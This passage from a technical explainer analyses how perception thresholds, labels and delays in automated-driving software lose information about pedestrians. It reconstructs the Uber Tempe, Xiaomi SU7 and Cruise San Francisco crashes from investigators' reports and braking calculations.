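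A third option, slowing down gently, might have a D of 4. If the pedestrian steps out, its average collision cost might be 100, because a collision would be less likely and less severe. Its total cost is then 6 when p is 2% and 7 when p is 3%, less than either alternative. It continues to have the lowest total cost until p reaches 16%.

If the prediction program discards every path with a confidence below 10%, the planner receives no path into the road. Then p is zero and continuing carries no penalty, so the car drives on at full speed no matter how high the designers set C.

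### What thresholds and labels remove

Autoware has several such cut-offs. The earliest is CenterPoint's minimum score of 0.35. Later in the chain, Autoware Foundation's *Out of Lane* includes a minimum confidence for predicted paths. Autoware Foundation's *autoware obstacle cruise planner*, the manual for an older module, describes a check that uses only the most confident path of an object outside the car's trajectory. If a cyclist had a 55% chance of staying out of the lane and a 45% chance of entering it, this check would treat the lane as clear.

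The thresholds are meant to prevent false activations from weak detections. According to the crossing manual, the detector misclassifies some trees and poles as pedestrians, and users can turn on a setting to ignore stationary "pedestrians" that suddenly appear at crossings with traffic lights. With this setting on, the system would also ignore a real person who had just come into view and was standing still.

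The class label affects the pedestrian's predicted path. *map_based_prediction*, from an older copy of the manual, lists the label among the inputs that the prediction program needs. If the detector labels a person crossing the lane as a car, the program may predict a path along the lane instead. In the Uber collision in Tempe in 2018, the label kept changing, and the predicted path changed with it. How much of a predictor should depend on class is still a research question. In *Road User Specific Trajectory Prediction in Mixed Traffic Using Map Data*, Boekema, Moustafa and colleagues (2025) studied it for roads shared by vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians.

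Assumptions about traffic rules can remove information too. According to ROS Index, an online catalogue of robotics software, Autoware's prediction program makes no predictions for pedestrians near a red pedestrian light. The crossing module does not yield to them either. A pedestrian who crosses on red therefore depends on the other modules and the emergency brake.

Some objects fit none of the labels. Autoware has labels for eight kinds of road user and vehicle, including "animal", as well as "hazard", "unknown" and two labels for things the car can drive over or under. The clustering program can detect a mattress on the road, but the tracker does not rely on the program's estimates of size or orientation. The crossing module can be set to stop the car for unknown objects, but it has no setting for animals, so it would not make the car yield to a horse correctly labelled "animal".

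### How delays add up

He and Shi's average of 522 milliseconds counts from the arrival of the sensor data. Before that, the laser has to sweep past the pedestrian, which takes 50 milliseconds on average and 100 at most with a lidar that completes ten scans a second. Every later stage that runs on its own timer can add a similar wait. Three unsynchronised stages, each running ten times a second, add 150 milliseconds on average and up to 300, even if their computations take no time. At 50 km/h, the car travels 2.1 metres in 150 milliseconds and 4.2 metres in 300.

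Slow cases also become more common as the number of stages grows. If each of five stages is slow 1% of the time, independently of the others, at least one is slow in about 5% of cycles.

Estimating a velocity takes more time. If each scan locates the pedestrian with a typical error of 10 centimetres, two scans a tenth of a second apart give a speed with a typical error of 1.4 m/s, which is as large as walking speed. A planner that acts on two scans will therefore often be wrong about whether the pedestrian is moving at all. Five scans reduce the error to about 0.3 m/s, but they span 0.4 seconds, during which the car travels 5.6 metres.

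Autoware's designers have removed one source of delay. An earlier version merged the results of two detectors and had to wait for the slower one. If either result was missing, it produced no output. The current tracker queues results as they arrive and publishes on a fixed timer. It also compensates for delay by moving each object forward to its expected position at the time of publication.

This compensation works well for a person who keeps walking at a steady pace. But when someone who was standing still steps into the road, it still places them on the kerb because it extrapolates from their earlier motion. The controller has a related weakness, as it compensates for brake and engine delay with one fixed value. The Autoware Foundation acknowledges that the effect of delay cannot be completely eliminated, especially when speed changes suddenly.

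### Scoring a detector against the present

Researchers usually test a detector by comparing its output with the image it analysed, however long the analysis took. Mengtian Li, Yu-Xiong Wang and Deva Ramanan proposed a stricter test in *Towards Streaming Perception* (2020). At each moment t, they compare the detector's latest finished output with the true positions of objects at t. A slow detector therefore scores lower when objects move while it is computing.

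Li and colleagues ran this test on driving videos with 30 labelled images a second. They measured average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. The most accurate detector scored 38.0 in the ordinary test but only 6.2 in the streaming test. The fastest detectors also did badly because they missed too many objects, and models of intermediate speed did best. Li and colleagues improved the score further by forecasting where objects would be when the output was ready. They also found that a detector sometimes does better by waiting for a new image than by starting at once on an old one.

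Later researchers trained the detector itself to make the forecast. In *Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception* (2022), Jinrong Yang and colleagues trained a fast network to predict the positions objects will have in the next image. DAMO-StreamNet, a successor from 2023, reached a streaming score of 43.3 on the same dataset, higher than the slow detector's ordinary score in 2020. Faster processors account for some of this improvement.

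These networks forecast about 33 milliseconds ahead, the interval between two images. That covers the detector's delay but not the half-second an entire system may need. A longer forecast would also have the same problem as Autoware's tracker, because earlier images may not show that a pedestrian is about to step out.

### Why detection accuracy is a poor guide to safety

Average precision treats a missed pedestrian ten metres ahead like a missed pedestrian 60 metres behind. Jonah Philion, Amlan Kar and Sanja Fidler proposed weighing mistakes by their effect on the planner in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020). They trained a planner on human driving and ran it twice on each scene, once with the true objects o* and once with the detected objects o. Each run gives a probability for every position x the car might occupy at each future moment t. Their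 score adds up the differences between the two:

PKL = Σ_t Σ_x p(x_t|o*) · ln[ p(x_t|o*) / p(x_t|o) ]

A perfect detector scores zero. Suppose the planner would stop with 90% probability at one moment if it had the true objects. If the detector misses the pedestrian ahead and that probability falls to 10%, the mistake adds 1.76 to the score. If it misses a parked car far behind and the probability falls only to 89%, the mistake adds about 0.0005.

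Philion and colleagues then generated scenes in which their score and standard measures disagreed about which mistakes were worse. Human judges agreed with the planner-based score 79% of the time. But the score measures how much a mistake changes the plan, not how much harm it does. It also inherits the planner's faults, so if the planner has learned to ignore people at the kerb, a detector can miss them all without penalty.

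A test that measured driving performance was less favourable to planner-based scores. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023), Tim Schreier and colleagues put 16 detectors into a complete driving system in a simulator. A standard score that combines average precision with errors in position, size and velocity predicted driving performance better than average precision alone. The researchers advised against relying only on planner-based scores.

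*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao and colleagues, 2025) evaluates the driving itself. It starts from real recordings and adds artificial camera views from places the car might have reached if it had driven differently. The driving system also has to plan from those views, which tests whether it can recover from its own small errors. The resulting scores accounted for about 80% of the variation in full closed-loop simulation results, compared with 70% for the best earlier method that didn't use such a simulation. The method rates the driving system as a whole, so a developer still has to find out whether perception or planning caused a bad score.

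### Remedies and their costs

Passing full probability distributions to the planner would prevent the error in the cost example. Suppose the best estimate puts a pedestrian half a metre outside the car's path, with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. A planner that uses only the best estimate treats the path as clear, while one that uses the distribution can account for the 5% chance that the pedestrian is in the way.

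The extra computing is considerable, since checking fifty objects with six possible paths each against 30 candidate trajectories at 100 points in time takes 900,000 checks per planning cycle. The probabilities must also be accurate, because a planner that acts on inflated ones will brake constantly. Even with accurate probabilities, the vehicle can come to a stop in a crowd. A person walking at 1.5 m/s can reach any point within 4.5 metres in three seconds, so every path has some risk. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause called this the "freezing robot problem" in 2010.

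Detecting obstacles regardless of class helps with the mattress. Autoware does this by clustering and by sending laser points to the planner. But clustering takes longer as the number of points grows, and the Autoware Foundation recommends against it where processing time is critical, except over a short range. Classification is also still needed, because the Autoware Foundation says that obstacles should not include grass, water splashes, smoke, newspapers or plastic bags, and the software has to recognise a plastic bag in some way to leave it out.

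*Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Yihan Hu and colleagues, 2023) presents UniAD, a system that addresses the hand-off through joint training. UniAD has separate parts for tracking, mapping, prediction and planning, but they exchange learned lists of numbers instead of finished boxes and labels. All the parts are trained together, so an error in the final plan can change what the tracker learns to pass on. UniAD's planned paths were about half as far from the human drivers' paths as those of ST-P3, an earlier jointly trained system, and its collision rate was 0.31%, compared with 0.71% for ST-P3.

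Those results came from comparisons with fixed recordings, in which the plan has no effect on what happens next. UniAD did much worse on Bench2Drive (2024), a closed-loop test in a simulator, where it successfully completed only about 16% of the routes. HiP-AD, a 2025 system that also trains perception and planning together, successfully completed about 69%.

UniAD was also slow. The developers of VAD, a rival system from 2023, measured it at 1.8 plans a second, or about 556 milliseconds per plan. That is longer than Autoware's average for the entire chain, though the hardware differed. The smallest version of VAD produced 16.8 plans a second by describing the scene more compactly, so jointly trained systems do not have to be slow. A more lasting drawback of joint training is that developers can no longer replace one part without retraining or at least retesting the others. Autoware's designers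 wanted to preserve the freedom to replace parts individually, but the Autoware Foundation concedes that separating the stages reduces performance, for instance because perception spends time on objects that the planner does not need.

Autoware now offers alternatives to its rule-based planner. In version 2.0, developers can switch to the Diffusion Planner, a learned planner that also uses tracked objects from before the prediction stage. It therefore doesn't rely on a handful of predicted paths, but it still doesn't receive objects that the detector discarded. On 11 November 2026, the project also released AutoE2E, an end-to-end model.

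UniAD's mistakes, like those of other end-to-end models, are harder to trace than a modular pipeline's. UniAD still produces boxes and maps that engineers can inspect, but its planner does not work from them alone, so a correct box around a pedestrian does not prove that the planner took the pedestrian into account.

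## The Uber collision in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's automated-driving unit hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's own sensors and software, and an Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's logs. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The car was then about 107 metres away, and full braking would have stopped it within about 22 metres.

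### The last six seconds

The road was dry and had working street lights. Herzberg was walking from the central median towards the right-hand kerb, well away from any crosswalk. The car was in the right-hand lane, travelling at about the speed limit of 72 km/h (45 mph).

| Seconds before impact | Car's speed | Software's label for Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 km/h | Vehicle | None |
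| 5.2 | 72 km/h | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 km/h | Vehicle and other, alternating several times | Stationary or along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 70 km/h | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
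| 1.2 | 70 km/h | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |
| 0.2 | 65 km/h | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The car was slowing slightly because it was due to turn right at the next junction, not because of Herzberg. The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but delayed braking for one second. It then sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown, which may not have begun by the time the operator turned the wheel, 0.02 seconds before impact. The car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h (39 mph). The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

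### How the software lost her path

The sensors worked, since the system tracked something at Herzberg's position from the first detection until the crash. The perception failure was in classification. The software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", and it never classified her as a pedestrian.

Wrong labels were dangerous because Uber's prediction software relied heavily on them. The software used labels to assign likely goals to objects, so a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would normally be expected to continue along that lane. It then combined the goal with the object's earlier positions to predict a path. Whenever the label changed, however, it stopped using the earlier positions. It therefore treated Herzberg as a new object, with no record of which way she was moving. Objects labelled "other" had no goal either, so the software predicted that they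 would stay where they were.

Even the correct label, "pedestrian", would have helped only if the software had kept it. The designers had not provided for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, so the software assigned them no goal. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a supporting document from the investigation, explains that the software could still predict their path from their measured speed if it continuously labelled them as pedestrians.

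Herzberg's earlier positions would have been enough to predict the collision. She was about 3 metres from the median kerb 5.6 seconds before impact. By 3.9 seconds she had just entered the left through lane, about 6 metres from the kerb by the road's dimensions, which gives a walking speed of roughly 1.8 m/s. The lane was 4.1 metres wide, so at that speed she would reach the car's lane 1.6 seconds before impact. In the log, she is partly in the car's lane at 1.5 seconds. A program that extended her path in a straight line could therefore have predicted the conflict when the car was 74 metres away. Braking at 2.7 m/s², which is gentler than hard braking, would have stopped the car in that distance.

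The assumption that Herzberg was stationary also affected the car's steering plan. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to pass to the right of her, treating her as a motionless object on the left side of the car's lane. But she was walking to the right, and within 0.3 seconds she had moved far enough to make the manoeuvre impossible.

### One second without braking

Uber's engineers defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required decelerating at more than 7 m/s² or increasing the deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. When the software detected one, it began what Uber called action suppression. It withheld the planned braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. Uber added this delay to prevent false activations. It had some reason to worry about rear-end collisions, since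 other vehicles had rear-ended its test cars in 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents it had recorded in automated mode.

The software did not alert the operator when the hold started. After the one-second hold, it braked as hard as the two limits allowed if that could still prevent a collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard only to make an impact less severe.

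Together, these rules left almost no chance that the car would brake hard in a real emergency. The hold began only when the car needed to exceed its limits to avoid a collision. One second later, the car would be closer to the hazard and would need to brake even harder, unless the hazard had moved away or the software had found a way around it. The hold therefore suited false alarms, which tend to disappear, but if a person stayed in the road, the operator had to avoid the collision.

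The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the hold began. Stopping in that distance required a deceleration, v²/(2d), of 8.4 m/s². That was above Uber's limit but below the 9.0 m/s² (0.92 g) that police found the car could achieve on that road. When the hold ended, the car had about 3.5 metres left and would have needed 46 m/s² to stop, about five times what its tyres could deliver.

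### What earlier braking would have achieved

The logged speeds make it possible to estimate the impact speed if the car had started braking when the software recognised the emergency. The car slowed from 69.5 to 65.2 km/h during the hold and to 63 km/h by the time of impact. If its speed changed evenly between those readings, it travelled 22.3 metres in the last 1.2 seconds. The speed v after braking over a distance d follows from

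v² = v₀² − 2·a·d

where v₀ is 19.3 m/s (69.5 km/h) and a is the deceleration. With an immediate 7 m/s², the car reaches the impact point at 7.8 m/s, or 28 km/h. Braking that builds up gradually gives less favourable results:

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at the impact point |
|---|---|
| Actual crash | 63 km/h |
| Up to 7 m/s², building up at 5 m/s³ (Uber's limits) | 56 km/h |
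| Up to 7 m/s², building up at 20 m/s³ (Uber's limits after the crash) | 37 km/h |
| 7 m/s² at once | 28 km/h |
| 9.0 m/s² at once | Stops 1.6 metres short |

These figures assume a straight path, no delay in the brakes and a pedestrian who stays at the impact point. Even a 0.2-second delay would change the last result to an impact at 23 km/h. The gradual cases start from zero deceleration, and including the slowing already under way would lower the 56 km/h figure to about 50. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would also have made the car arrive 0.4 seconds later, and Herzberg would have walked more than half a metre further in that time. Since the car hit her slightly to the right of its centre and she was walking to the right, it might then have struck her only a glancing blow or missed her.

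Removing only the one-second hold would have achieved little, because Uber also limited how fast braking could build up. Under that limit, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum braking of 7 m/s², longer than the time it had left. To stop within both limits, it would have had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact, when the software still predicted that a bicycle would stay in the next lane.

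These results partly support Russell's argument for putting the objective in the car. Uber's software already predicted paths and planned around them, but in an emergency a fixed rule overrode the planner. Like a goal-based agent's decisions, the rule's response depended only on whether the car could avoid the collision. A cost function that included impact speed would have favoured braking even when a collision was certain, because an impact at 28 km/h has only a fifth of the energy of one at 63 km/h. But it would have made a difference only in the last 1.2 seconds, because the software did not predict a collision until then.

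### Why Volvo's brakes were off

The Volvo came from the factory with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the car's brake module could not prioritize one system's braking command if both sent one.

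Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on. The company varied Herzberg's walking speed and angle in 20 ways, based on the video from the car. The brakes came on 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact, and the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 cases because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at under 16 km/h (10 mph).

Volvo had an interest in this result, and the simulation assumed perfect sensors. The simulated outcomes also look slightly better than the system's stated limits would allow, because Volvo rated pedestrian braking for speeds up to 43 mph, just below the Uber car's speed, and for a speed reduction of at most 28 mph. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing body, provided some independent support with a physical test. It drove a standard XC90 at the Uber car's speed towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle,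 and the XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it.

An ordinary emergency brake, which has no measure of harm either, would therefore probably have saved Herzberg or reduced the force of the impact. Unlike Uber's system, it could brake hard at once without waiting for a person. Russell's remark that Uber had disabled emergency braking is true of Volvo's system, but Uber's own software could still brake at up to 7 m/s², though only if this would prevent the collision.

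### Probable cause and what Uber changed

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system. She was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked down again about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before impact.

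The agency also listed three failures by Uber as contributing factors: inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators, and not addressing automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It attributed all three to a weak safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

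Uber had no safety division, and its head of operations also served as safety manager despite having no background in safety. In autumn 2017 the company cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, partly to run more cars. The cars had cameras pointing at the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, such checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy. Investigators found no sign that, before the crash, anyone had reviewed recordings of the Tempe operator.

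Uber also had ample warning about pedestrians away from crosswalks, a situation its software did not account for. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians. Uber even trained its operators for this with motorised dummies that crossed in front of the car.

In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green objects to treating the operator's inattention as the main cause. He argues that she was bound to lose vigilance after 72 uneventful trips around the test route, and he finds it inexplicable that Uber's role was treated as merely contributory. This is a strong criticism of the design, since NTSB itself wrote that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. It is less convincing as a complete defence of the operator, because watching a show while driving goes beyond letting one's mind wander. NTSB's finding is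 not a legal judgment of fault, however, and the important point for a developer is that Uber relied on a person without checking whether that person was watching the road.

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day and resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. By then it had made these changes to the cars:

| Before the crash | After the crash |
|---|---|
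| A new label discarded earlier positions | The software keeps earlier positions |
| No goal of crossing away from a crosswalk | Crossing anywhere is a possible goal |
| One-second hold in emergencies | No hold |
| No hard braking merely to reduce an impact | Hard braking even if a collision is certain |
| Volvo's warning and braking off | Both on, with new radar frequencies and a priority rule |
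| One operator, with occasional video checks | Two operators, with live monitoring of the driver's attention |

Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. It reported that this version recognised a pedestrian 88 metres away and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The test supports the explanation of what went wrong, although it used a crash that the engineers already knew about. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the hold, but only for speeds up to 25 mph, where a needless stop is less dangerous than at 45 mph.

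The company also set up a safety department and began building a formal safety-management system. Another developer has since acquired the unit. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* records that in April 2024 the agency closed its recommendation to complete that system.

### Could the operator have stopped in time?

Uber's design relied on the operator to notice the hazard and brake without any prompting. The NTSB examined whether an attentive operator could have done so. At the crash site, a police officer driving slowly in the dark could see a colleague in clothes similar to Herzberg's from 194 metres away. But that officer knew where to look, and the Uber car had been coming out of a curve, where drivers tend not to look beyond their own lane. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding.

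This estimate is probably cautious. The NTSB appears to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds that a full stop takes from the time remaining before impact. But a car braking to a halt covers about half the distance it would at constant speed in that time, so an operator could have braked somewhat later and still stopped in time.

An operator watches the road differently from a driver, though. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a 2026 simulator study, people supervising an automated car made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later than people who were driving, and with less time to collision. Most of the drivers acted before a hazard fully developed, for instance when they saw a pedestrian approaching the road.

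### Two, five or eight seconds of notice

People in takeover experiments usually get more help than Uber's operator had, because a warning tells them that the automation is switching off. Mok and colleagues (2015), in *Emergency, Automation Off*, note that people are likely to be highly distracted when they have to take over from highly automated cars, and they had their 30 participants watch a video. In an earlier experiment with the same warning times of 2, 5 and 8 seconds, the 27 participants had nothing else to do. After about ten minutes of automated driving in a simulator at 45 mph, they heard "Emergency, automation off" and had to steer through a curve where roadworks closed one lane.

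All the participants with 5 or 8 seconds stayed in their lane. Three of the nine with 2 seconds did not: one drove off the road, one drove into the oncoming lanes and one hit an excavator. Nine people per group is too few to establish a safe minimum, and steering around visible roadworks is different from braking for a pedestrian at night. But these participants mostly watched the road and heard a clear warning, whereas in Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

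### Taking over without avoiding the crash

A person can take the wheel without yet dealing with the hazard. Louw, Markkula and colleagues (2017), in *Coming Back into the Loop*, measured the two separately. They divided 75 drivers in a motorway simulator into five groups of 15. During automated driving, two groups had a clear view, and one of these repeated numbers aloud. The other three saw light fog, thick fog, or thick fog while answering quiz questions. After 100 seconds the view cleared and a yellow symbol appeared as a prompt to check the road. In two of the six events in each drive, the car ahead braked at 5 m/s² three seconds later, and a driver who did nothing would hit it within three more seconds.

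Drivers with a clear view switched off the automation after 3.7 seconds on average, compared with 4.5 seconds in thick fog. Yet all five groups started to brake or steer away in earnest at about the same time, after 4.7 to 5.1 seconds. How quickly drivers took control did not predict whether they crashed. Every driver who crashed had started the avoiding manoeuvre when the time to collision was below about 3.3 seconds, and had braked without steering. Some drivers who responded equally late avoided a collision by steering.

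All the collisions happened the first time a driver faced a braking car during the automated drive. Half the participants had encountered braking cars in an earlier manual drive, whereas a real operator may not have faced an emergency in months, so the experiment may underestimate the danger.

### Crashing with eyes on the hazard

Uber later added cameras that detect when an operator looks away. They would probably have detected this in Tempe, but watching the road is not always enough. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 Volvo employees. Each person supervised a car that followed another at up to 70 km/h and drove almost flawlessly for half an hour. The car ahead then swerved, revealing a stationary dummy car or a full rubbish bag about three seconds away. The test car braked by itself in the first experiment but not in the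 other two, which involved 76 people.

Of those 76 people, 21 (28%) hit the object while looking at it. Reminders kept their eyes on the road and hands on the wheel but did not prevent these crashes. Some participants had received explicit instructions about the system's limits in training about a week earlier, but these did not prevent the crashes either. Victor and colleagues conclude that people also have to understand that they need to act. After the car had driven faultlessly for half an hour, some apparently expected it to deal with the obstacle.

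The 28% can't be applied directly to public roads, because it includes collisions with the rubbish bag, which a driver might reasonably worry about less than a stationary car, and because the participants knew they were in a test with a safety driver on board. But it does weaken the assumption behind Uber's hold. Even an operator who saw Herzberg might have waited for the car to brake, although the system relied on the operator to act.

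### The Xiaomi SU7 crash of March 2025

Seven years after Tempe, a crash in China showed that a quick takeover may achieve little. On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car hit a concrete barrier at roadworks on an expressway in Anhui province, killing three students. It had been travelling at 116 km/h with Navigate on Autopilot, a driver-assistance feature that requires supervision. According to Xiaomi's timeline, reported in CarNewsChina's *First fatal accident involving Xiaomi SU7 claims three lives on Chinese highway* (2025), the driver switched the feature on at 10:27 p.m., received a mild distraction warning one minute later, and received a warning to hold the steering wheel at 10:36.

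At 10:44:24 the car warned of an obstacle and began to brake. One second later, according to Carscoops, the driver took over, turned the wheel 22 degrees left and applied 31% braking, then 38% a second after that. The car was still going about 97 km/h shortly before it hit the barrier.

Accounts differ on how long the driver had to react. TechNode's *Five key facts about a dramatic Xiaomi EV crash that kills three* (2025) gives no more than three seconds after the warning, whereas KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* puts the impact three seconds after the driver took over, or about four after the warning. At the logged speeds, the car would have covered about 90 metres in three seconds or 120 in four. Braking at 7 m/s², it would have needed 74 metres to stop from 116 km/h.

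If the car had braked that hard as soon as it gave the warning, it could have stopped in either case. A driver who took one second to take over would have travelled 32 metres before full braking started. That driver could still have stopped with four seconds in total, but with three, the car would have hit the barrier at about 54 km/h. These estimates assume good grip and leave out the car's own braking during the first second.

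The driver took over faster than most people in the simulator experiments, but the recorded braking was far from full. That fits what Louw and colleagues found about the gap between taking control and avoiding a collision. Xiaomi, which supplied the data, has a stake in how people judge the handover. Even by its account, the car warned the driver when stopping required almost immediate full braking, and then relied on a driver who first had to work out what was happening.

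## The Cruise collision in San Francisco, 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a robotaxi with nobody inside to take over ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco. The car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). A human-driven Nissan had hit the pedestrian first and thrown her into the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi braked, hit her, ran over her and stopped. A twentieth of a second later it started moving again to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries.

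The most detailed account is a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise (2024) released in redacted form with a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Cruise hired both firms, and Smith's *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (2024) notes that the law firm's clients also included GM. Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) merges the two reports into one timeline and advises readers to assume that they show Cruise in the best light. The reports' findings against Cruise are therefore more convincing than those in its favour.

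### Seventeen seconds at Fifth and Market

The two cars had been waiting side by side at a red light, with the robotaxi in the right-hand lane. After the light turned green, the pedestrian stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal, and crossed from right to left. Times in the table count from the moment the robotaxi hit her.

| Seconds | Robotaxi's speed | Event |
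|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 9 km/h | She enters the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | 22 km/h | She leaves the robotaxi's lane |
| −4.7 | 24 km/h | She stops in the Nissan's lane, blocked by oncoming traffic |
| −2.9 | 28 km/h | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h without braking |
| −1.17 | 29 km/h | She separates from the Nissan |
| −0.78 | 30 km/h | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.55 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | 31 km/h | The software commands braking and a slight turn to the right |
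| 0 | 30 km/h | The front bumper hits her |
| 0.23 | Slowing | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | Up to 12 km/h | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 5.8 | Slowing | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers a second stop |
| 8.8 | 0 | It stops for good, with a rear wheel on her legs |

### How the software lost a pedestrian it had tracked

The robotaxi's lidar first detected the pedestrian 38 seconds before the impact. The software classified her correctly and tracked her until the Nissan hit her. Two seconds before that first collision, the paths it predicted for her and the Nissan already indicated a crash. But the planner checked those paths only for conflicts with the robotaxi's own route, not for a collision between two other road users or where a person might land after one.

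The Nissan carried the pedestrian on its bonnet and roof for 1.7 seconds. Within a second of the first collision, the robotaxi was classifying and tracking her only intermittently. It braked because it detected something in the space ahead, and Cruise had programmed it to treat any unidentified object as a possible person. That was a better fallback than the changing labels in Tempe, but it was slow. The brake command came half a second after she landed in the lane, and the car had slowed by less than 1 km/h when it hit her.

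Exponent calculated that, even with the delay in the brakes, the robotaxi would have narrowly avoided the pedestrian if it had commanded braking the instant she landed. No real system could respond with zero computing time, so avoiding her this way was mostly a theoretical possibility. Braking a few tenths of a second later would still have made the impact less severe.

The car would have had more time to respond if it had driven more slowly. Koopman criticises it for accelerating from 9 to 22 km/h while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would be out of the way in time. California law requires drivers to slow down, or take other action as necessary, for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The car kept accelerating towards her after she had left its lane, although she was standing in traffic a few feet to the side. If it had held 22 km/h from then on, the logged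 speeds imply that she would have landed about 13 metres ahead of it instead of 6.55. With the same half-second response and ordinary hard braking, it would have stopped in about 7 metres.

### What an attentive driver would have done

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the pedestrian either. It used standard reaction times of 1.1 to 1.6 seconds for an expected hazard and 2 to 3 seconds for an unexpected one at night, plus 1.1 to 1.2 seconds of braking. A driver who reacted only when she landed in the lane would have hit her before touching the brake. Waymo designed NIEON to replace this method of using standard reaction times.

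The conclusion is weaker for a driver who saw the Nissan hit her. That collision came 2.9 seconds before the second impact, slightly less than the 3.1-second total of the fastest reaction and braking times. But as with the NTSB's estimate for Tempe, comparing times overstates how hard it was to stop before reaching her. The robotaxi was about 23 metres from the point of impact when the Nissan hit her. A driver who reacted in two seconds would have travelled 16 metres before braking, needed about 5 more to stop, and ended up about two metres short of her. A driver who took three seconds would not have braked before the impact. Exponent says that some drivers would have noticed the first collision and responded, while others would have missed it because of glare, the windscreen pillar or surprise.

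Exponent was much firmer about what should have happened next. An alert driver would have known that the car had hit something and "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation." (The Nissan's driver fled, so this describes a careful driver and not every driver.)

### Why a frontal impact counted as a side impact

After a crash, Cruise's software chose a response in three steps. Sensors first detected the contact. The collision system then used the most recent object tracks to work out what the car had hit and whether the impact was at the front, the rear or one side. From these and other details, it estimated the severity of the collision, which determined the manoeuvre.

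The second step failed. Just before the impact, the pedestrian was lying so low and close to the car that the lidar could detect only one raised leg, bent outwards towards the next lane. The resulting track placed her beside the car, although the front bumper had hit her. The software therefore recorded a side impact, which it ranked as less severe, and selected an "outermost lane stop" instead of an emergency stop.

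Even then, the car should have stayed where it was, because it was already in the outermost lane. But the edge of that lane was mislabelled in the car's map, so the software did not classify the spot as a stopping place, and the car drove on to find another. According to Quinn Emanuel's review, it could have continued for up to 100 feet. It stopped after 20 feet because the pedestrian's body held it back and made a wheel spin. The software registered the mismatch in wheel speeds as a vehicle fault and stopped the car without identifying the cause.

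### The minimal risk condition

The pull-over was meant to put the vehicle in a "minimal risk condition". California's regulations define this as a low-risk state that an automated vehicle enters by itself when its driving system fails or when a human driver does not take over on request. Cruise also applied the idea after collisions. Koopman points out that, despite the name, SAE International's standard requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, not the lowest risk available.

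Leaving the lane is usually a good idea, because a car that stops in traffic may be hit from behind and can block an ambulance. Cruise's rules for technical faults made the response depend on how well the car could still drive. With moderate faults, it pulled over to a safe place. With more serious ones, it slowed gradually while avoiding places such as junctions. It stopped quickly in its lane only if it lost its main driving functions entirely. There was also public pressure to keep lanes clear, as San Francisco's emergency services had complained dozens of times about robotaxis in their way. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, suggests this pressure as a possible reason for the immediate pull-over, though neither investigation confirmed it.

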